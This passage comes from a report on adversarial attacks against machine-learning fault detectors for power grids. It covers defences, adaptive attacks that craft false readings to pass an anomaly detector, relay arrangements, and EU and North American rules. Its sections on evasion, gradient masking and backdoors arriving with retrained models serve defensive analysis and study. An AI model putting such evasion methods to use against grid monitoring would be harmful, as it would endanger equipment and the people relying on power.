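Adversarial training was the only defence that held up against every attack tested, and it did so on all three networks. However, it raised the error rate on untampered data from 10% to 23%. Pozdnyakov and colleagues avoided this increase by training the network on a quick attack at one fixed strength, but the network then had no protection against attacks half or twice as strong. FaultGuard also trained at a single strength and did well against attacks a quarter as strong, so this weakness may depend on the data.

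A loss of 13 points is hard to justify for a model that nobody may ever attack. If an attacker falsifies one check in 100,000, as in the earlier example, and hardening stops every attack, it would still cause about 13,000 extra ordinary errors for each attack it stopped. Hardening would be worthwhile only if one hidden fault cost more than all those errors together. That could be true for a large transformer, but not for a routine gearbox inspection.

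Pozdnyakov and colleagues recommend the combined defence as good protection against most attacks, and it lost only one point on untampered data. But in their tests it scored between 0.39 and 0.44 on the three networks against a white-box method that takes many small steps, which an attacker with full knowledge would choose. On the simplest network, two other attacks also brought its score down to about 0.5.

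Distillation kept accuracy at 0.87 and 0.81 against two white-box attacks, but the attacker with only a stand-in network cut it to 0.26. This was the oddest result, because knowing less should not make an attacker more effective. These white-box attacks follow the gradient, the slope that indicates which way to push each reading. Distillation makes the slope nearly flat without correcting the network's mistakes. The stand-in network has a normal slope, and changes designed on it still fool the original. This effect, called gradient masking, can make a weak defence look excellent in a test that uses only gradient attacks.

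The study reports one accuracy figure for all 28 faults and normal operation combined, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors were missed faults, false alarms or one fault mistaken for another.

### A detector for transformer relays

A differential relay on a transformer compares the current going in with the current coming out and trips if they don't match, so an intruder who falsifies one of the current readings can disconnect a healthy transformer. Jahromi, Khalaf and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a more secure reconstruction-based anomaly detection model*, worked on a detector that checks the readings whenever the relay is about to trip. The detector is an autoencoder trained only on genuine faults, so readings it reconstructs badly probably don't come from a real fault.

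An attacker can get past it by adjusting the false readings until the autoencoder rebuilds them well. This turns the usual objective round, since the attacker now wants a small error and the defender a large one:

max over *θ* of E[ min over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *M*(*x* + *δ*)) ]

where *M* is the autoencoder with weights *θ* and *L* is the difference between the readings and its reconstruction of them. The training data contained no false readings to start from, so the researchers took random sequences and altered them until the detector accepted them. They then trained the detector to rebuild those sequences as badly as possible.

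In one study, researchers simulated 62,208 faults and compared four kinds of autoencoder. Before training on altered sequences, the detectors caught none of them. Afterwards they caught all of them, provided that the same attack method had produced the training and test sequences. When the methods differed, each detector caught either all or none of the sequences. After training on one method, two of the four detectors caught none of the sequences from a second method. When trained on that second method instead, all four caught every sequence from all three methods tested.

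This improvement came with more false alarms for the simplest autoencoder. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real attacks, fell from 88.7% to 76.8% with two of the three methods. The test included 1,000 attacks and all were caught, so the detector misclassified about 300 genuine faults as attacks, up from about 130. If the protection blocks a trip whenever the detector reports an attack, each of those errors becomes a missed fault on a transformer.

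The best design, a convolutional network, made no such mistakes after training on any single method. If the researchers used their whole test set of some 6,200 genuine faults, its true error rate is probably below one in 2,000. The detector also runs only when the relay is about to trip, which is rare. All the protection in WECC's region operated 1,223 times in the last quarter of 2025, so an error rate of one in 2,000 would mean less than one error a quarter. FaultGuard's detector is in a much worse position because it checks every reading.

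The 100% detection rate is less impressive because it covers only forgeries made before the detector was hardened. Jahromi and colleagues generated 500 altered sequences that fooled the original detector, then used half to retrain it and half to test it. They did not test the hardened detector against new sequences designed to fool it.

### Noise, rounding and cleaning

The abstract of Nicolas, Orozco and colleagues (2025), *Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems*, names adversarial training, Gaussian augmentation (adding random noise to the training data) and feature squeezing (lowering the precision of the inputs, much like rounding) as defences, but the paper reports no results for any of them. Its tables contain only the damage done by three attacks.

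The data came from a laboratory power system with 37 scenarios, of which 28 were cyberattacks and eight were natural events such as short circuits and line maintenance. Under adversarial attack, the network's accuracy fell from 77% to between 47% and 69% when it only had to separate cyberattacks from the other scenarios, and from about 61% to between 5% and 16% when it had to name the scenario. Nicolas and colleagues list a combination of adversarial training and feature squeezing as future work, so the paper is not evidence that the three defences work.

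Other studies give a little evidence on noise, most of it discouraging. Training on noisy data made one jet-engine forecast much worse under attack. In the chemical-plant tests, the network with the sensitivity penalty scored 0.74 under moderate random noise, compared with 0.46 for the undefended network. Under the most damaging deliberate attack, however, it did worse than the undefended one.

Input cleaning tries to remove the attacker's change before the model receives the readings. Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models*, proposed this for models that identify grid events from phasor measurement unit data. The defender adds noise to a suspect reading to mask the attacker's change. A diffusion model, trained to turn noisy data back into clean data, then removes the noise and, if the method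 works, the attacker's change as well.

The cleaner is trained separately from both the classifier and the attacks, so it isn't tailored to particular attack methods as adversarial training is. But it may also remove signs of the fault. The autoencoder in the wind-turbine study lowered accuracy on untampered data by four points, and the one for the chemical plant lowered it by 13. Repeated denoising also takes time, which is acceptable for a maintenance forecast but probably not for a relay that must act within milliseconds.

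### Physics-informed and Bayesian models

A physics-informed network has a second term in its training error, which grows when its outputs break a physical law. For a fault detector, Basnet and Sen (2026), in *Robust Fault Detection and Classification in Power Systems*, used

total error = data error + *λ* × physics error

where the physics error measures departures from Ohm's law in the three phases and *λ* sets its weight. On simulated faults on the 13-bus feeder, this network detected faults with 99.86% accuracy. The five ordinary models they compared it with scored between 99.34% and 99.72%, and two of those were very slightly better at naming the fault's type.

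"Robust" in the title of Basnet and Sen's paper refers to random noise of 2% to 5% and to small training sets. They first tried noise of up to 20%, then capped it at 5% to keep the models stable. They didn't test the models against a deliberate attack.

Better evidence comes from state estimation, the calculation of voltages across a grid from scattered measurements. In *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2025) simulated data manipulation at one critical point of a grid. In the best case, the physics-informed network was about 93% more accurate than an equivalent ordinary one. In a follow-up, *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026), they trained the network only on untampered data, then attacked it with false readings that stay physically plausible and pass the standard consistency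 check. On the 118-bus test network, adjusting the balance between data and physics automatically during training made the estimates more robust to these attacks.

If this carried over to fault detection, it would avoid the biggest drawback of adversarial training. It may not carry over easily, because a state estimator has many measurements that the power-flow equations tie together, while a fault model may have only one relay's. A fault also changes the network, so the equations for the healthy grid no longer hold during the fault that the model has to detect. In December 2025, Oelhaf and colleagues still listed physics-informed models as a task for future research.

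A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one fixed value. It combines the results from many samples of these weights, and if the samples disagree, the answer is uncertain. An operator could set aside uncertain answers. *Adversarially Robust Fault Zone Prediction in Smart Grids With Bayesian Neural Networks* proposes this method for locating faults, with the aim of reducing both false alarms and the effect of attacks. In *Fortifying smart grid stability*, Efatinasab, Susto and Rampazzo (2025) used uncertainty to detect attacks and reached an accuracy of 0.994, but on simulated data about grid stability instead of faults.

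Earlier researchers had claimed that Bayesian neural networks are inherently robust. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Attacking Bayes* and found the networks highly vulnerable to fairly simple attacks, even with the most careful training methods. Using uncertainty to detect altered inputs also failed. They also found conceptual and experimental errors in the earlier studies. They didn't test power-system models, so the fault-zone proposal might do better, but it needs an equally thorough test before a utility relies on it.

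### When the attacker knows the defence

*Attacking Bayes* is a reminder of how easily a weak test can flatter a defence. An adaptive attack is a test in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to defeat it too. For a system like FaultGuard, with a classifier *f* and a detector *D*, the attacker needs a single change *δ* for which

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y* and *D*(*x* + *δ*) = "genuine"

Most tests search only for changes that meet the first condition, then count how many of the resulting readings the detector catches. The search does not favour changes that would get past the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector might choose a slightly less damaging change to avoid being caught, and the published score doesn't measure how often that would work.

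Hardened models raise a similar problem, because adversarial training moves the boundary between the labels, and input changes designed for the old boundary often fail. A fair test uses changes calculated for the hardened model.

| Defence | What the attack aimed at |
|---|---|
| FaultGuard's detector and hardened networks | The fault networks, with no search for changes that also pass the detector |
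| Chemical plant, hardened networks | Apparently the hardened networks themselves |
| Chemical plant, autoencoder | Weaknesses of the autoencoder itself not studied |
| Transformer-relay detector | The detector as it was before hardening |
| Wind turbine, both defences | No particular model, since the attacker followed a fixed rule |

The entry for the chemical plant's hardened networks is inferred from the distillation results. A flattened slope can hinder only an attacker who calculates changes from the distilled network, so the researchers must have attacked that network and not the original. They presumably did the same for the other defences, so the 0.71 to 0.72 that adversarial training kept in the worst case is probably the most trustworthy figure for any of these defences. Pozdnyakov and colleagues call for a study of the autoencoder's weaknesses.

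A single attack can satisfy two conditions at once, since Abdelsamie and colleagues used the same false readings to trip line differential relays and fool the learned check on them. Testing FaultGuard this way would take little work, because its dataset is public and its networks are small enough to harden in under two hours.

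## What limits the damage when the model is wrong, and what do the rules require?

A fault-detection model's errors do the least damage when a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model can still act, such as a conventional relay, a second sensor or a technician on a routine visit. Most of these safeguards limit either missed faults or false alarms, but not both. Rules in Europe and North America require larger companies to protect their networks and data. The EU's AI Act also explicitly covers attacks on models, but that part probably won't apply to most maintenance models.

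### A relay that works beside the model

A utility can connect a learned model and a conventional relay to the same breaker in different ways. Let *m* be the share of faults a device misses and *f* the share of harmless disturbances on which it trips. If their errors are independent and either device may open the breaker,

missed faults = *m*₁*m*₂  false trips = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂

If both must agree before the breaker opens,

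missed faults = *m*₁ + *m*₂ − *m*₁*m*₂  false trips = *f*₁*f*₂

The table uses made-up rates, with each device missing 1% of faults and tripping on 0.1% of harmless disturbances. In the attack columns, the attacker controls the model's output but can't tamper with the relays.

| Arrangement | Missed faults | Missed faults, attacker silences the model | False trips | False trips, attacker triggers the model |
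|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay alone | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Relay or model | 0.01% | 1% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Relay and model | 1.99% | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| Any two of two relays and the model | 0.03% | 1.99% | 0.0003% | 0.2% |

If either the learned model or the relay can trip the breaker alone, an attacker who fools the model can disconnect a healthy line at will, but can't make the protection miss more faults than the relay would miss by itself. If both must agree, the attacker can block trips for real faults but can't cause more false trips than the relay would. Adding a second relay and requiring any two of the three devices to agree limits both errors, but the extra relay must be bought and maintained.

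In practice, a relay's errors and a model's errors aren't independent, because both often take their currents from the same instrument in the substation, and a reading falsified there can mislead both. The relay may also fail to trip on the small fault currents from solar plants and batteries, where the model is most needed. It does little about slow wear. A relay can disconnect a transformer whose insulation has broken down, which protects the rest of the grid, but by then the transformer is already damaged.

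### Checking the readings

CISA advises operators to train staff to check a model's output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. A second temperature sensor reveals a false reading from the first, which limits both missed faults and false alarms. But it has to be bought and maintained, and when the two sensors disagree, the operator doesn't know which one is wrong. It also helps little if both send their readings through the same compromised gateway. Checking readings against physical laws costs less because it uses existing measurements, but it misses false readings that obey those laws.

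An intruder on the plant's network can't alter an oil sample that a technician takes by hand and sends to a laboratory. Staff still have to act on the result, and at North Hyde they had one that called for action almost seven years before the fire.

Authentication attaches a code to each reading so that the receiver can tell whether anyone changed it on the way. The code needs to cover the time of measurement, or an attacker could replay an old, genuine reading from when the equipment was healthy. Many older field devices can't produce such codes, and somebody has to issue and replace the secret keys for thousands of devices. The fastest trip messages inside a substation have to arrive within about three milliseconds, which leaves little time to create and check a code. Authentication also doesn't help if the attacker has altered the sensor itself.

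### Separate networks and one-way links

CISA recommends that the plant push data out to an AI system without giving it standing access to the plant's network. When data must reach business networks, it recommends one-way transfer through a staging area that staff can audit. An intruder in a manufacturer's cloud could then read a wind farm's data but couldn't use the same link to reach its controllers.

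A one-way link restricts where an intruder can go, but it carries false readings out as easily as true ones, so the model can still be wrong. The model's warnings and retrained versions also have to get back to the control room. If the warnings come by phone to a planner, a poisoned model can mislead the planner but can't operate anything. If an engineer loads each retrained version onto a controller by hand, a backdoor can come in with it. A one-way link also prevents suppliers from making remote repairs, the convenience that led owners to connect these sites in the first place.

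CISA suggests asking vendors whether their products can run on site without constant access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. A maintenance model that can would keep working through an outage like the one that cut off Enercon's turbines in 2022, at least for the data it can still collect locally.

### What a person can catch

Human confirmation mainly limits the harm from false alarms. A planner who checks the vibration record before stopping a turbine may see that nothing is wrong. CISA wants operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of real events, which matters a great deal when most alarms are false. Confirmation takes staff time, and a relay acts too quickly for a person to confirm its decision first. CISA also warns that staff who rely on a model may miss what the model misses and lose the skill to run equipment without it.

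A missed fault raises no alarm, so to find one the utility has to inspect some of the machines that the model classifies as healthy. If a crew inspects a random 5% of them each month and always recognises a fault, its chance of finding a particular hidden fault within six months is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Inspecting every machine once a year would find a lasting fault within 12 months. Either scheme limits how long an attacker can hide a fault, but it reduces the saving that justified the model. The fictional generator owner in CISA's guidance aims to cut maintenance costs by 15% and downtime by 25%, but has no separate target for missed failures.

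### Running without the model

CISA recommends that operators set performance thresholds below which they return to conventional automation or manual control. This limits how long either error can continue, but only if somebody notices that the model has gone wrong. With a maintenance model, the error may become apparent only when a machine breaks.

CISA's worked example therefore includes a statistical check that flags unusual values in the maintenance system's predictions. The system has read-only access to plant data, and a log records every input and output with its time. Such a check would probably have flagged the sudden jump in one of the falsified jet-engine forecasts, but it could easily have missed the one that stayed flat, because no single value in it was unusual. The log wouldn't stop either attack, but investigators could use it to see what readings the model received.

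The utility must keep the old relay settings current and let staff practise the fallback before they need it. An attacker may even want to trigger the fallback, because operators who switch the model off after a flood of false alarms also lose its real warnings.

### Advice and law

Every action in CISA's guidance is voluntary, according to its disclaimer. CISA also doubts whether the field is ready for certification, because current AI standards fit office computing better than operational technology. It advises that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

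NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is also voluntary. NIST describes it in the summary as groundwork for later standards and practice guides. It sets no pass-or-fail standard, so a utility can't comply with it or violate it.

In Europe, binding duties come mainly from the AI Act, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity and a cybersecurity code for the electricity grid. In the United States and much of Canada, they come from the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

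| Text | Binding? | Applies to | Attacks on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, 2025 | No | Any operator | Advice on testing, monitoring and fallback |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | No | Anyone | Defines and classifies them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for electricity | Mainly makers of AI "safety components" | Requires protection where appropriate |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national laws | Mostly medium and large companies | Only as a general matter of data security |
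| EU electricity code | Yes | Companies that matter for cross-border power flows | Only as a general matter of data security |
| CIP standards | Yes | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Only as a general matter of system security |
| Lithuania's remote-control law | Yes | Wind and solar sites above 100 kW | Not addressed |

### Is a maintenance model a "safety component"?

Annex III of the AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in managing and operating the supply of electricity. The Act's requirements on poisoning and altered inputs apply to a fault-detection model only if it fits that description.

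The EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026 with an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The maker decides the intended purpose. A system meant only to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or provide convenience has no safety function.

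For infrastructure, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) proposed a stricter test, under which a system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. Systems that only inform or support people would fall outside it. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

On that test, most maintenance models look exempt. *Critical Infrastructure*, from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines because the existing safety systems keep working independently. It also excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of likely outages, because the system is one precaution among several and doesn't act by itself.

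However, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by an Irish law firm, lists six safety functions from the draft guidelines, including detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if ignored. A model that monitors transformer bushings for moisture seems to fit that description rather well, given what happened at North Hyde.

The examples also seem inconsistent. The Service Desk includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, comparing it to an emergency button, even though the bridges can be managed without it. Yet it excludes predictive maintenance for roads partly because the infrastructure can function without the model. The difference may be urgency, since a lorry can bring down a bridge immediately while a worn part can wait for its inspection. The Service Desk lists anomaly detection on electricity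 grids as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability or shutdowns, and as exempt when an operator checks the anomalies or uses them to improve later operation, though one product could easily do both.

The Service Desk's argument that a wrong outage warning creates no outage also has a gap, because it covers only false alarms. For missed faults, the argument has to be that other precautions will catch the problem, which is true only while the utility keeps those precautions. If a utility cuts its inspections because the model seems reliable, the model gradually becomes the main precaution, though the utility's paperwork may still describe it as an efficiency tool. The Act can hold a company that changes a system's purpose in this way responsible as if it were the maker, but a slow change in habits is hard to spot.

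*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, stresses that a system can qualify as a safety component because of the consequences of its failure, whatever purpose its maker states. That would support treating a bushing monitor as a safety component. The draft's emphasis on direct protection supports the opposite conclusion, and a court might have to choose between the two readings.

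A learned relay that opens a breaker most likely counts as a safety component, while a model that only ranks gearboxes for next year's inspections probably does not. For systems in between, the classification will depend heavily on how the maker describes the intended purpose.

According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft covers only users that a member state has designated as "critical entities" under a separate EU directive, so the same model could be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small solar park. The Act also lets makers exempt systems that only prepare for a human assessment. Under the Commission's draft, a system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation, such as "this transformer is healthy", does not qualify, so the exemption would seldom apply to a fault model that already counts as a safety component.

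### What Article 15 would require, and when

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Makers must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with ready-made components used in training, and inputs designed to make the model err. These threats correspond closely to the poisoning and evasion attacks in the laboratory studies. Makers can also use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, so a conventional relay beside the model could count towards compliance.

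It doesn't set a figure for any of this. The maker must declare the model's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. But a buyer would learn more from the model's recall and false alarms, with and without an attack, and can ask for those figures in the contract.

Technical standards should fill in the detail, because the Act presumes that a system built to an official harmonised standard complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out. The others, which makers would need to know what Article 15 requires in practice, were still in preparation.

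Partly for that reason, the July 2026 law delayed the high-risk rules. For the uses in Annex III, including electricity, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. For machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, which also cover wind turbines. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

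A maker that has lawfully sold one unit of a type before the deadline can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Public authorities using older systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply, according to McCann FitzGerald. Fault models need regular retraining, and the recital that explains this grace period doesn't address whether new training data count as a significant design change. If they don't, a model type first sold in November 2027 could be sold indefinitely without meeting Article 15.

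### Europe's general cybersecurity rules

The EU's NIS2 directive (2022/2555) already applies to much of the electricity sector, broadly to companies with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. These companies must manage risks to their systems and suppliers, keep backups and plan for incidents. The directive defines security to include the authenticity and integrity of data that a system stores, sends or processes, so it plainly covers falsified transformer readings, whether or not a model uses them. Member states had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

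A company has to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The reporting period doesn't start if staff mistake an attack for an ordinary failure, as they did at the second Polish plant.

The electricity code, Delegated Regulation 2024/1366, goes further for some companies. Authorities identify those where a cyberattack could seriously disrupt power flows between countries, and these companies must regularly assess their risks and apply minimum or advanced controls, depending on their importance. This focus on individual companies suits a national grid operator much better than many small farms with the same equipment, the kind of target attacked in Poland. Many such farms may also be too small for NIS2 to cover.

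In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament banned companies from certain countries from remotely controlling sites above 100 kW. The threshold covers solar installations on large roofs and is far below the level at which most owners would come under NIS2. But an attacker can feed false readings to a model without controlling the plant.

### North America's 15-minute test

The CIP standards are mandatory, and US fines can exceed a million dollars per violation per day. They cover the bulk electric system, which generally means equipment at 100 kV and above. Within that system, the standards apply to a device if its loss or misuse would affect the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes.

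A learned relay on a 345 kV line could do harm within milliseconds, so the standards would clearly cover it, and its owner would have to control who can access it and manage changes to its software. A model that forecasts transformer failures over months normally wouldn't be covered, even if a missed failure eventually caused a much larger outage. The standards also exclude the distribution feeders in many of the attack studies, because their voltage is too low.

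One CIP standard requires utilities to protect real-time data sent between control centres from tampering. It doesn't cover the link from a substation to its control centre, where a forged reading would be just as useful to an attacker.

These rules are hard to apply to cloud services because they assume that a utility can list its critical devices and put a guarded perimeter around them. A utility can't easily do that when a cloud company shares its servers among customers and moves work from one server to another, so running a control system in the cloud is close to impracticable under the current wording. Since January 2024, revised standards have made it clearer how utilities may keep sensitive system information with a cloud provider, and NERC opened a project in 2023 on rules for cloud services more generally. An advisory fault model in the cloud will often avoid the problem because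 it doesn't meet the 15-minute test for coverage.

### What the rules leave out

None of the binding rules covered here limits the share of faults a model may miss, whether or not it is under attack. There is no equivalent of the type tests used for relays, so the utility has to write its own test into the contract, and a small owner may not have the staff to do that.

Reporting duties have a similar weakness, because they apply only once somebody has recognised a significant incident. If an engineer finds a poisoned training set and deletes it before it causes harm, the authorities may never hear of it, and other utilities that bought data from the same supplier might not either.

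The gaps in the rules are widest for the slow, advisory models that utilities already use. For example, a US utility might use a cloud-hosted model to forecast failures in neighbourhood transformers. These transformers are below the voltage at which the CIP standards apply, and the forecasts work over months. The AI Act doesn't apply to a system used only in the United States, and CISA's advice is voluntary. Unless a state regulator or a contract demands more, the utility decides how many transformers its crews should still inspect after the model classifies them as healthy.
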